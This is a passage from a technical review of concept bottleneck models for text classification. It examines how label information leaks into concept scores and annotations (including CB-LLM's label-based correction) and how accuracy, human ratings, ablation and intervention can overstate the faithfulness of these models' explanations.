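The closest published match to the worked example is in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022). Lockhart and colleagues generated points in four clusters, one above another. The concept is true of the upper two clusters, and the label alternates from bottom to top, just as sentiment alternates when the service scores are put in order. Knowing whether the concept is true therefore doesn't help predict the label. Averaged over 20 runs, accuracy was 49.5% with hard scores and 85.6% with soft scores. One concept was enough because the prediction layer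 compared each point with its three nearest neighbours, and so was not limited to a single threshold.

### Missing concepts and related concepts

These experiments show that concept scores carry label information, but not why a model would need it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give two reasons: the set of concepts lacks something the task requires, or the scorer cannot represent how the concepts are related.

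Mahinpei and colleagues had already built a small synthetic example of a missing concept. It has three independent concepts, each true half of the time, and the label is positive if at least two are true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can predict the label with 75% accuracy, because the two agree in half of the cases, which settles the label, and a guess is right half of the time in the rest. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy when λ was 0.1 or less. Its two scores contained information about the third concept. Given one case where the third concept was true and one where it was false, either score could be used to tell which was which about 75% of the time.

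Havasi and colleagues tested the same idea on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". They withheld groups of concepts and compared soft joint models with hard models. The soft models were more accurate, but the gap closed when the researchers gave the hard models extra, unnamed concepts to learn freely. This suggests that the soft models had been leaking roughly the information missing from the concept vocabulary.

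Related concepts are a problem because the scorer usually scores each one separately. "Has fur" and "has scales" never occur together, but a scorer that is uncertain about an animal may give both a moderate probability. A prediction layer with soft scores can learn what such a pair of values indicates, while one with hard scores receives only the rounded values. The same would apply to "the staff were friendly" and "the staff were rude", although one review can contain both.

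Havasi and colleagues illustrate leakage with the same subtraction as in the worked example. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts don't distinguish them. But a scorer that recognises the animal can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, and the prediction layer can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

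Their bird results show that this can be severe even with a complete vocabulary. When they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, species accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.1%, while the share of photographs with all 112 concepts correct fell from 47.7% to 0.1%. The second measure is strict, since a model that judged each concept correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right for only about 3% of photographs. But the drop still shows that the model's concept predictions got worse as its species predictions improved. In sequential and joint models with soft scores, intervening by replacing the scores with the correct values also lowered label accuracy, because it erased information that the prediction layer relied on.

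### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) varied the conditions for leakage one at a time on a synthetic table of numbers and two sets of synthetic images. They measured leakage about the label (CTL) and about other concepts (ICL), and identified four main causes.

With **weak concept supervision** (a low λ), training penalizes concept errors less and leakage rises. This leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues tested two image models that had perfect concept and label accuracy and differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When they replaced every concept score with its annotated value, the first model's label accuracy did not fall, but the second's ended up 67 points below the accuracy that the annotated values allow. The second model's scores had all been on the correct side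 of the cut-off, but its prediction layer had relied on other information in them.

As λ rose, leakage fell but levelled off above zero. At very high values of λ (around 10 and above in these experiments), the models could fail to learn the task properly.

An over-expressive representation can hold more information than its concept needs, including information about the label. If the annotations are yes or no, even a probability is over-expressive, and a logit can hold still more because it has no upper or lower limit. Models with logits leaked more than models with probabilities even at their best settings, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector of numbers, and Parisini and colleagues found leakage in these models at every setting they tried.

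Newer measurements on images support this. *Measuring What Matters* reports label leakage equal to 5.2% of the label's entropy for a standard concept bottleneck, 9.8% for a concept embedding model and 10.8% for a model that represents concepts as probability distributions. A fourth design scored close to zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the two leakiest designs is unreliable.

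Parisini and colleagues made the concept vocabulary incomplete by removing about a third of the concepts from each dataset. A prediction layer trained on the remaining annotated values could reach only 66% to 79% accuracy, down from 100%. Leakage was higher with the incomplete vocabulary in eight of nine model comparisons. Stronger concept supervision reduced the extra label information in the concept scores, but the scores still contained a lot of information about other concepts.

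**The prediction layer may be misspecified.** A linear layer gives each concept one fixed weight, but in some tasks a concept's effect on the label depends on context. In product reviews, "describes the item as small" is praise for a hearing aid and a complaint about a pizza. Joint training can compensate for the fixed weight by raising the "small" score for hearing aids and lowering it for pizzas.

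Parisini and colleagues tested this by making the label depend on combinations of concepts, and leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. On one of the image datasets, a linear layer trained on the annotated values reached 86% accuracy. Joint models with soft scores reached 99.8% despite strong concept supervision, while hard models stayed at 85%. The soft scores had apparently come to encode the combinations that the linear layer could not represent. This is a problem for the usual advice to keep the prediction layer linear so that people can read its weights, because the scores those weights apply to no longer mean what their names suggest.

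Most of these causes can affect text bottlenecks, because their prediction layers are usually linear and no short list of concepts covers everything in a review that bears on its rating. The effect depends largely on how the bottleneck is trained. Parisini and colleagues used joint training in their experiments, which allows the scorer to change and supply missing information. A frozen language model cannot change, so a missing concept makes the prediction layer rely more on any label information already in the scores but does not add to that information.

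### What is particular to text

Researchers have largely not measured how much label information a frozen text scorer's output contains. There is reason to expect some, because tone can affect a whole text, and the digit and bird images have no close equivalent. For example, a review's praise for the pasta also affects the tone of its sentences about the waiter.

One common way to score concepts is to compare embeddings. The developer turns both the text and the concept's name into vectors and uses their cosine similarity as the score, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If both have length one, the similarity of a text t to the concept k₁ is the dot product k₁ · t. A linear prediction layer with weights w₁, w₂ and so on then computes

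w₁(k₁ · t) + w₂(k₂ · t) + … = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …) · t.

On the right-hand side, the concepts have merged into one direction in the embedding space. Training can set this direction to any mixture of the concept vectors. If one of those mixtures lies close to the direction that separates positive from negative texts, the layer can classify by sentiment through concepts unrelated to it. Each new concept whose vector is not a mixture of the existing ones makes more directions available. With as many such concepts as the embedding has dimensions, every direction is available and the bottleneck no longer restricts the layer. Mahinpei and colleagues found much the same behavior with random concepts on images.

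Embeddings contain the sentiment information that such a layer would need. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, studied eleven text embedding models and found that a linear classifier could recover a sentence's sentiment from its embedding with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet cosine similarity separated positive from negative sentences by a margin of only 0.003 to 0.064, so a single similarity score may reveal little about tone. But as the worked example shows, a small difference is enough once a second score cancels out the rest. Moghadasi did not build a concept bottleneck, so it is an inference that this happens in practice, and random variation in the scores could hide such small differences.

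Another common scorer is a language model that answers a question such as "Does this review mention the service?", with the probability of "yes" as the soft score. These scores may be subject to a version of the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines, following earlier psychologists, as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". In a sentiment task, the label is the global evaluation, so a halo effect would add label information to every concept score.

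The evidence for this comes from language models that grade texts. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that language models' scores for different qualities of a text, such as fluency, correlate with one another significantly more than human scores do, even when GPT-4 does the scoring. In the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models judge one criterion at a time, partly to avoid such effects. TBM also asks about each concept separately, but the model reads the whole review each time, so the review's tone can still affect every answer.

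The higher correlations could come from more consistent grading rather than a halo. Random errors in people's scores weaken the correlations between them, so a more consistent grader would show stronger correlations even if it kept the qualities separate. These studies also concern grades and verdicts, so we can only infer that the probability behind a "yes" shifts with a review's tone in the same way.

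If a review's tone shifts the concept score, asking for a plain yes or no would hide most of the shift. It would not help with borderline reviews, where a warm tone might be enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". A developer who uses a language model to annotate the training data would record that wrong answer as the correct value.

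## How does the label get into the concept annotations?

The label can enter the annotations by accident, as when a language model marks "good price" as present because a review is positive. Some developers use the label deliberately, to correct annotations they think are wrong. The clearest example for text is CB-LLM, which Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024).

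### The CB-LLM pipeline

The version of CB-LLM for text classification takes five steps to build.

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class separately. Each prompt contains four hand-written examples, which for negative Yelp reviews are "Overpriced", "Unappetizing food", "Unprofessional service" and "broken products". The lists together form the vocabulary, with 208 concepts for SST2 (film reviews), 248 for Yelp, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia.
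2. An embedding model gives every training text a provisional score on every concept, which is the dot product of their two vectors.
3. A rule called Automatic Concept Correction changes these scores according to the text's label.
4. A language model such as RoBERTa, with a layer of one neuron per concept on top, learns to produce the corrected scores from the text alone. This is the concept scorer.
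5. A linear prediction layer learns the label from the scorer's outputs, after any negative outputs have become zero. A penalty pushes most of its weights towards zero, so that fewer concepts matter for each class.

Using embeddings avoids calling a language model for every pair of text and concept, which would take more than 266 million calls for DBpedia's 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts. The embedding model needs to process each text and each concept only once.

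The correction works as follows. Let s_i(x) be the provisional score of text x on concept i, let y be the text's label, and let M(i) be the class for which ChatGPT listed the concept. The corrected score, which the scorer then learns to reproduce, is

t_i(x) = s_i(x) if s_i(x) > 0 and M(i) = y, and t_i(x) = 0 otherwise.

In this example, a positive review says "The food was great, though overpriced." The concepts below come from the Yelp prompts, but the scores are invented.

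| Concept | Listed for | Provisional score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | Positive | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Great value for the price | Positive | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.45 | 0 |
| Unappetizing food | Negative | 0.28 | 0 |

The rule correctly deletes "unappetizing food", which had a positive score only because the review and the concept are both about food. But it also deletes "overpriced", which the review states, and keeps "great value for the price", which the review contradicts. If the same sentence appeared in a negative review, the rule would keep "overpriced" and delete "delicious food".

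In an even clearer example from AG News, one of the hand-written concepts for business news is "the symbol like $". A sports report about a $10 million contract contains that symbol, but its corrected score for this concept is zero because the report is not business news.

The rule makes fewer mistakes when a concept can hardly occur outside its class. For example, the DBpedia concept "the artist's born date" really is absent from an article about a village. But that concept contains the class name "artist", so the rule is most accurate for the concepts that come closest to restating the label.

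### How much of the label the corrected scores contain

After correction, a non-zero score on any concept reveals the text's class with certainty. If 300 of 500 positive reviews and 300 of 500 negative ones have a positive provisional score for "overpriced", a positive score gives no information about the label. The correction sets the 300 scores in the positive reviews to zero, so every review with a non-zero score is now negative, and the concept carries 0.40 bits about the label. If every review had a positive provisional score, the corrected score would carry the full 1 bit.

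The bird annotations of Koh and colleagues also depended on the label, but species could share an attribute. In CB-LLM, each concept belongs to only one class, determined by the prompt that produced it.

CB-LLM's training is sequential, which normally keeps label information out of the scorer. Here the scorer still gets that information from the concept scores it is trained to reproduce. The class determines which half of the Yelp concepts should score zero, so the scorer has to learn to classify the review in order to reproduce the scores well, including the score for "overpriced".

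If an auditor uses the corrected scores as the annotated values, they will find no leakage in a scorer that reproduces those scores perfectly. A fair comparison therefore needs annotations made without the label.

### Better annotations or hidden labels?

The correction clearly raises accuracy. Sun and colleagues obtained these results with RoBERTa as the language model. The last column gives the results for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier without concepts.

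| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.12% | 94.07% | 94.62% |
| Yelp | 93.12% | 98.06% | 97.78% |
| AG News | 90.09% | 94.53% | 95.08% |
| DBpedia | 98.31% | 99.28% | 99.17% |

On Yelp, the correction removes about 70% of the errors. With GPT-2 instead of RoBERTa, accuracy also rises on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 3.8 points.

These gains are real in the sense that the model does not see the label at test time. The correction applies only to training texts, and the finished scorer receives only the text. An earlier workshop paper, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), makes the same point. CB-LLM classifies 98% of Yelp test reviews correctly, but that figure can't show whether its "overpriced" score measures overpricing.

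Sun and colleagues justify the correction by saying that embedding scores depend on the quality of the embedding model and may not match human reasoning. They take the rise in accuracy as a sign that the correction fixes inaccurate scores. Their concern about embedding scores is sound, since Moghadasi found that cosine similarity hardly separates positive sentences from negative ones, so "delicious food" and "unappetizing food" may well get similar scores for the same review. But accuracy would also rise if the correction only added the label to the scores. The project page for *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* describes the step as "ensuring concept-class alignment", which fits either explanation.

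Label accuracy is weak evidence of concept quality. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three image bottlenecks that learn from a vision-language model's annotations instead of an expert's. The bottlenecks could often predict the right label from poor concepts, and their label accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

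The correction also leaves many errors in place, because it removes scores on concepts from the wrong class but never changes the order of concepts within the right one. In a randomly chosen example, a Yelp reviewer praises a restaurant's food, sushi and helpful staff. The five concepts that contribute most to CB-LLM's prediction are "Responsive concierge service", "Quiet and relaxing atmosphere", "Engaging podcasts", "Quick and easy setup" and "Clear signage for directions". All five are favourable, but none mentions food. A scorer that had learned little besides the class could produce this list, but so could one that had accurately learned bad embedding scores. Human raters still preferred CB-LLM's explanations to the baseline's.

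That baseline offers a rough comparison. It uses Llama 3 to annotate 1,000 texts per dataset, with no correction by class. With RoBERTa, it reached 92.70% on SST2 and 95.34% on Yelp, which is 2.6 and 2.2 points better than uncorrected CB-LLM. This suggests that better annotations can provide part of the gain without any use of the label. On AG News and DBpedia, though, the baseline was within half a point of uncorrected CB-LLM. It also had far fewer annotated texts on the larger datasets, so the comparison can't settle how much of the gain comes from each source. (The paper says that uncorrected CB-LLM significantly outperforms this baseline. That holds on all four datasets with GPT-2, but with RoBERTa the baseline is ahead on three of them.)

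A cleaner experiment would assign the concepts to classes at random and then apply the same rule. The correction would then delete correct and incorrect scores alike, but the remaining scores would still reveal the class. If accuracy on Yelp stayed near 98%, the label alone could explain the gain. If it fell back to 93%, removing errors would matter more. No one seems to have published such an experiment on text.

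Developers can avoid tying a concept to one label by annotating it on examples from different classes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which concerns image models, has an annotating model mark a concept as present or absent in each of 25 images. The images come from across the classes to avoid biasing the concept towards particular classes, and an image can have several concepts or none. An annotator working this way on text could mark a positive review as "overpriced".

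The label can still influence the annotations when each image is checked for the concepts. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an object detector to look for concepts in each image and keep only the detections that meet a calibrated confidence threshold. This should remove many absent concepts, but the detector looks only for concepts that a language model listed for the image's own class. If "orange body" is on the list for goldfish but not for cats, an orange cat is annotated as lacking an orange body. The method's statistical guarantees do not cover this error, because they concern how well the selected concepts represent the image's own class.

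### Removing "overpriced"

Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to test directly what a concept score measures. They switched off "overpriced" in the trained Yelp model, which they call unlearning the concept. They did this because people disagree about what counts as expensive, so a developer might want a model that ignores complaints about price.

Predictions changed from negative to positive for 2,726 of the 38,000 test reviews, about 7%. Sun and colleagues ran a separate natural language inference model, BART-large-MNLI, on these reviews to see whether "overpriced" followed from the text. The model found strong entailment in 2,162 of them, or 79%. In a smaller study of "unappetizing food", 370 predictions changed, and the inference model found the concept in 313 of those reviews, or 85%.

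The other 564 reviews in the "overpriced" study show that the concept could decide a prediction even when the inference model did not clearly find it in the text. This would be expected if training on the corrected scores had made the "overpriced" neuron respond to negative reviews in general. But the inference model may have missed some complaints. One Yelp reviewer elsewhere in the paper complains, without using the word "overpriced", that a $25 haircut now costs $32. Other reviews may have fallen just short of what counted as "strongly". Finding out how many of the 564 reviews complain about price would require reading them.

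The 2,162 reviews are also hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not report how often the inference model finds "overpriced" in negative reviews whose predictions stayed the same. If that rate were 20%, then 79% would be good evidence that the neuron responds to price, but if it were 75%, the result would mean very little, because complaints about price would be almost as common in reviews whose predictions did not depend on the neuron.

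The correction does the most damage to positive reviews that call a place overpriced, since it gives all of them a score of zero on that concept. If the neuron still responds to such reviews at test time, the scorer has learned something about price despite the correction. If it doesn't, it detects "overpriced, in a negative review", and its name is misleading. The unlearning study can't distinguish these cases because every prediction in it started out negative.

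The study's worked example suggests that the scorer has not simply copied the class. The reviewer is shocked by the prices but loves the lobster tails, and the model first predicts "negative". When "overpriced" is switched off, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" dominate the prediction. These concepts come from the positive list, so they scored zero in every negative review in training, yet here they were already active when the model predicted "negative". The scorer may have detected the praise for the lobster, or it may have been uncertain about the class and activated concepts from both lists.

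### Annotators with an overall impression

A language model that annotates reviews can usually infer the label without being given it, and this inference may change its answers about individual concepts.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) measured a related effect in language models' assessments of the quality of business models. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business. The famous names shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the business model was the same. An endorsement differs from the tone of a review, so the effect of tone may be larger or smaller.

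A shift of that size would look harmless in any one concept. Suppose an annotator ticks a concept for 50% of negative reviews and 62% of positive ones, when the true rate is the same in both. That concept predicts the label correctly only 56% of the time. But if 100 concepts have the same shift and are otherwise independent, counting the ticks predicts the label about 89% of the time. Real annotations are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but small shifts can still add up in vocabularies with hundreds of concepts.

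*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a test in which a language model rates one attribute of an asset on a seven-point scale, either with no further information or with praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute. Developers could adapt this test for a concept bottleneck by keeping a review's sentence about the bill the same and changing the rest of the review from warm to hostile. Any change in the "good price" annotation would then come from the rest of the review. No one appears to have reported such a test for the annotations used in a text bottleneck.

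## Why do these models look more faithful than they are?

People judge an explanation by several standards that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what determined the prediction. It is plausible if it convinces its readers. It has explanatory content if they learn something beyond the predicted label.

Suppose a model classifies a restaurant review as negative and gives "the bill was too high" as the reason. If the model was actually responding to the reviewer's angry tone, this explanation is plausible and informative but unfaithful. "The review expresses negative sentiment" might be plausible and completely faithful, but it only restates the prediction. "Hypothesis Truthfulness", TBM's spurious cue in SNLI, is an implausible reason, but it is faithful and informative.

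Most evidence that developers offer for concept bottlenecks concerns accuracy, plausibility, or whether the prediction depends on the concept scores. Concepts that restate the label, and scores that contain hidden label information, can do well on all three, sometimes better than sound concepts.

### Accuracy close to a black box

Sun and colleagues present CB-LLM as an interpretable model that loses no accuracy. In their comparison of methods, they rate its explanations as faithful and those of TBM and of Tan and colleagues' model as not faithful. De Santis, Bich and Ciravegna similarly report that LICEM, a text model that represents concepts as embeddings, is as accurate as black-box models.

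Matching a black box makes a model more useful, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, and both faults can raise accuracy. A leaking score gives the prediction layer information that the vocabulary lacks. A label proxy lets the scorer do the whole task by itself, as in this invented sentiment model, where each concept scores +1 or −1 and a logit above zero means "positive":

logit = 3 × "positive sentiment" + 0.4 × food + 0.4 × service + 0.4 × price.

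The last three concepts can add or subtract at most 1.2, so they can never outweigh the first. The model is therefore exactly as accurate as its scorer is at recognising positive sentiment. If that scorer is a strong language model, the bottleneck can match a black box's accuracy, because the scorer is itself a black box and its score for the first concept determines the label.

High accuracy can also be legitimate. In restaurant reviews, separate judgments of the food, service and price may determine the rating almost completely. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model works this way, uses concepts that restate the label, or relies on label information hidden in the concept scores.

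### What human raters can establish

Sun and colleagues tested what they call "activation faithfulness" by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a concept and the five texts on which its neuron was most active. The workers rated their agreement that the texts fitted the concept, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three workers answered each question and were paid five cents per answer.

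| Dataset | CB-LLM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Average | 4.12 | 2.75 |

The averages clearly favour CB-LLM, although the two models tied on film reviews. But workers rated only 20 of the 1,148 concepts in the four vocabularies, five per dataset, so each dataset's figure rests on 15 ratings. Sun and colleagues also chose the concepts with the highest activations, where the model is most confident and the texts are most likely to fit them.

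It is also unclear what the baseline was. In the main text, it is the model trained on Llama 3's annotations, but in the appendix it is a random baseline, which pairs each concept with randomly chosen texts. Sun and colleagues used a random baseline in their earlier workshop paper, so the appendix's description may be left over from that paper. If the baseline was random, the tie on film reviews means that CB-LLM's neurons did no better there than chance.

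Even a large, well-documented study of this kind would show only that a neuron is active on texts that fit its name. In the earlier example of a leaking score, the five highest-scoring texts for "mentions service" would all mention service, so raters would give the concept full marks despite the leakage. A label proxy such as "positive sentiment" would also get full marks, because its highest-scoring texts would be glowing reviews. To notice leakage, raters would have to compare texts that are alike in what they say about the service but differ in sentiment.

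Raters can even mark a neuron down for not following the label. One of the film concepts with the highest activations, "Clever and unexpected humor", comes from the list for positive reviews, but the text that activates it most mocks a film whose humour consists of "knees in the crotch, elbows in the face and spit in the eye". A rater would reasonably mark the neuron down for this text, even though the text suggests that the neuron responds to humour as a topic and has not simply copied the class.

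In the second part of the study, workers saw a text, the predicted label and two explanations, each listing the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. They found CB-LLM's explanation clearly better in 27.7% of cases and slightly better in 22.3%, and the baseline's clearly better in 14.8% and slightly better in 13.8%. They found the two equally good in another 13.8%. These shares add up to 92.4%, so they are only approximate. The sample was again five texts per dataset, with three workers per question. Sun and colleagues discarded answers in which a worker's preference contradicted that worker's own ratings.

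A sample question shows how label information can lead workers to choose an explanation in such a comparison. It gives two explanations for the prediction "negative". The first lists poor customer service, rude staff, lack of follow-up care, an unattractive store layout and inaccurate medical bills. The second includes "excellent odor removal" and "competitive interest rates". Anyone can choose the first without reading the review, because all five of its concepts are complaints and the second list contains praise. One reason workers could tick for their choice was that the explanation was more relevant to the prediction.

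Automatic Concept Correction, which zeroes a text's scores on other classes' concepts, trains the scorer to produce this kind of agreement. In the workshop paper, workers preferred explanations from models with the correction to those from models without it, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the correction improves the explanations. It may, but workers would also prefer the corrected model if the correction only ensured that negative predictions came with lists of complaints.

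Sun and colleagues call this second measure "contribution faithfulness", but it measures plausibility, because the workers judge whether each list looks reasonable. The lists are faithful to the prediction layer by construction, since they rank concepts by weight times activation.

### Sparsity

Developers often make the prediction layer sparse so that each explanation contains only a few concepts. This can limit leakage because the layer has fewer scores from which to recover the label. For example, Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts for images predicted the label much less accurately when there were few of them.

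Sparsity does not prevent a model from relying on label proxies and may favour them. In the invented model, deleting food, service and price would not change any prediction, so a penalty on weights would tend to remove them. The remaining explanation would be as short as possible, but it would only restate the label.

CB-LLM's results with GPT-2 fit a similar pattern. Without the label-based correction, making the prediction layer sparse lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. With the correction, it did not lower accuracy on three datasets and lowered it by 0.02 points on the fourth. We would expect this if each corrected score contained so much information about the label that a few scores were enough to predict it, but more accurate concept scores could have the same effect. The workers in the earlier study showed little preference between explanations from sparse and ordinary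 prediction layers.

### Ablation

An ablation test removes a concept score, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the prediction changes. It comes closer to testing faithfulness than human ratings do, because the result depends on the model rather than on what readers find convincing.

Suppose a review complains about the food, the service and the bill, but the writer had a wonderful evening and can't wait to return. The invented model scores "positive sentiment" +1 and the other three concepts −1, so the logit is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and the model predicts "positive" with probability 0.86. Removing the proxy, "positive sentiment", lowers the logit to −1.2 and the probability of "positive" to 0.23, so the prediction becomes "negative". Removing any one of the other concepts instead raises the probability of "positive" to 0.90.

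The explanation correctly passes the faithfulness test, because the prediction did depend on the concept that restates the label. But the user learns only that the model predicted a positive label because the scorer had already scored the review as positive. The concept scores don't show why a review with three complaints was scored that way, which is what the user would want to know.

A score that leaks label information also passes the removal test. In the earlier example, "mentions service" and the redundant "mentions staff" had weights of 10 and −10, and a positive review that mentions service had a sum of 9 − 8 = 1. Removing the service score leaves −8 and flips the prediction. This removes both the concept and the hidden sentiment, so the test can't show which one changed the prediction.

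*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses ablation as its main test of whether a text model relies on its concepts. The system attaches small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module produces a set of numbers, called concept dimensions, and the prediction layer receives only those. The system learns the dimensions from the task's labels, without concept annotations, and language models name them afterwards from the phrases and texts that activate them. So there are no annotated values to measure leakage against, and nothing in training ties a dimension to the name it later receives.

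For each text, Ranjbar and colleagues ranked the dimensions by how much they supported the correct label, set the top ten to zero and recomputed the prediction. If a text had several correct labels, they removed the top ten for each. They then repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. The results are for GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, and are averaged over five training runs. The "concept penalties" push a model towards using a few dimensions that don't duplicate one another.

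| Where the concept dimensions are | Training | Drop in probability, top dimensions | Drop in probability, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several layers | With concept penalties | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| Several layers | Label prediction only | 0.371 | 0.003 |
| Final layer only | With concept penalties | 0.402 | 0.007 |
| Final layer only | Label prediction only | 0.488 | 0.008 |

In both pairs, the model that learned only to predict labels shows the larger difference between targeted and random removal. Ranjbar and colleagues explain the largest difference, in the last row, by noting that everything in that model passes through a single layer, so removing the top dimensions is bound to be disruptive. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model without concept penalties also had the larger difference when both models used several layers. On AG News the order was reversed,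 with a difference of 0.395 for the model with penalties and 0.049 for the one without. The size of the difference therefore doesn't reliably indicate which model has the better concepts.

Removing random dimensions is also a weak baseline. The prediction is close to a weighted sum, so removing the ten largest contributions will almost always lower it a lot, while most other dimensions contribute very little. In the system's toxicity model, ten dimensions accounted for 96% of the concept activity, and removing the top dimensions lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.347, compared with 0.003 for random ones. None of these figures depends on the dimensions' names, so shuffling the names would turn every explanation into nonsense without changing any ablation result.

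Ranjbar and colleagues write that a large difference in the ablation results shows that the model relies on the selected dimensions, but doesn't prove that each dimension is a clean concept or that the prediction depends only on understandable concepts. They add that some of the dimensions' names are too broad and a few are misleading. They therefore recommend reading the ablation results alongside other measures, including how concentrated and redundant the dimensions are and how well the evidence supports their names.

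One of their additional measures, "concept-label purity", also has a problem, because a label proxy would presumably do very well on it. It concerns how well concepts line up with classes, and they treat higher values as better. When they compared several systems on AG News, CB-LLM scored 0.820 and their own two versions scored 0.510 and 0.385, which is unsurprising given CB-LLM's label-based correction.

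### Intervention

When predictions improve after people correct concept scores by hand, developers take this as evidence that users can understand the model and fix its mistakes.

Suppose a reader decides that the review about the wonderful evening is negative after all. She changes "positive sentiment" to −1, the logit falls to −4.2, and the model predicts "negative". But to make this correction, she had to classify the review herself, so the concept value she entered was already the answer.

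Correcting the other concepts would not have helped. If the scorer wrongly gives "positive sentiment" −1, a user can set food, service and price to +1 and the logit will still be −1.8. A study that measured accuracy after such corrections would show a large gain, all of it from correcting "positive sentiment". The size of that gain would depend on how well users can classify reviews by themselves.

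When scores leak, accurately correcting one can make a right prediction wrong. In the service and staff example, a negative review that mentions service has scores of 0.7 and 0.8, so the sum is 7 − 8 = −1 and the model rightly predicts "negative". A user who sees the 0.7 may raise it to 1, since the review does mention service. The sum becomes 10 − 8 = 2 and the prediction changes to "positive". If she corrects both scores to 1, the sum is zero and the model has no basis for a prediction. Researchers therefore also use interventions to look for leakage.

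De Santis and colleagues describe LICEM's explanations as "more intervenable" than those of earlier models. The meaning of this result depends on which concepts people corrected, because a model that relies on a strong proxy for the label responds very well when that proxy is corrected.

Concepts can be useful for controlling a model's output even if they don't explain anything. Sun and colleagues also built a version of CB-LLM that generates text, using the datasets' class labels as its concepts. When they set the neuron for one AG News class to a high value and the others to zero, a separate classifier assigned the generated text to the intended class 85% of the time. A "sports" neuron is a sensible way to control a text generator, but it wouldn't explain why a classifier labeled a text as sports, because it would only restate the label.

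Ranjbar and colleagues went further and adjusted their toxicity model without using the concept names, so the method would have worked equally well if the dimensions had only been numbered. They trained a small set of multipliers on the concept dimensions to make the model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Swapping the group mentioned in a comment then changed the toxicity logit by 0.236 on average, down from 0.448, while F1 on the main toxicity label fell by about one point.

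### Unfaithful or empty?

Researchers agree that label proxies spoil an explanation, but they disagree about why. Ludan and colleagues say that a concept that performs the labelling task makes the bottleneck unfaithful. Wang and colleagues say that such a concept "explains nothing" and turns the bottleneck into "a renamed classifier". They list faithfulness as a separate requirement that their own criterion does not cover.

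A proxy does not make the explanation unfaithful under the definition used here. In the invented model, the score for "positive sentiment" determined the prediction, and the explanation shows that score with its true weight. The explanation is faithful but empty, because the difficult step, getting from the words of the review to a verdict, is still hidden. That step now happens inside the concept scorer instead of an ordinary classifier.

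Ludan and colleagues' choice of word has some merit, though. A user who sees four concepts and their weights will probably assume that the model combined four separate judgments. In the invented model this is false, because one judgment always decides the outcome. If the explanation includes the claim that the model breaks the task into parts, then a proxy makes that claim false. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation covers only the step from scores to label or the whole path from text to label.

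Wang and colleagues extend the criticism to every concept that a language model scores at prediction time, calling each judgment "as opaque as the original label". This is right for a proxy, but it seems too strong for a narrower concept like "complains about the bill". The scorer's inner workings are equally hidden in both cases, but the narrower judgment is much easier to verify because a user can check the score against a sentence or two. TBM also prompts GPT-4 to quote the passages that support each score.

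"Empty" describes proxies more usefully than "unfaithful" because people who think proxies are unfaithful will look for them with faithfulness tests such as ablation, which proxies pass. Detecting an empty explanation requires comparing the concept with the task itself.

Explanations based on leaking soft scores are unfaithful in the ordinary sense of the word. If the price score is low because the review is angry about a rude waiter, the explanation wrongly attributes the negative prediction to price. The same fault can occur with a concept whose name only sounds like a proxy for the label. If a developer defines "Customer Recommendation" as an explicit statement that the reviewer recommends the restaurant, but the scorer answers from the overall tone, the explanation refers to a statement that the review may not contain.

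The two faults also harm users differently. A restaurant owner who reads that her reviews are negative because they express negative sentiment will notice that this explains nothing and will read the reviews herself. If the explanation attributes the reviews to her prices when customers were angry about the waiter, she may cut her prices without addressing the complaints about the waiter.

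## Which tests detect label information in concept scores?

Tests for leakage compare a model's concept scores with a baseline that should not contain the hidden label information. The baseline can be annotated concept values, scores on random words, or the model's own scores after rounding. For text, the choice depends partly on the cost of annotation, because several tests require annotated concept values and few datasets have them.

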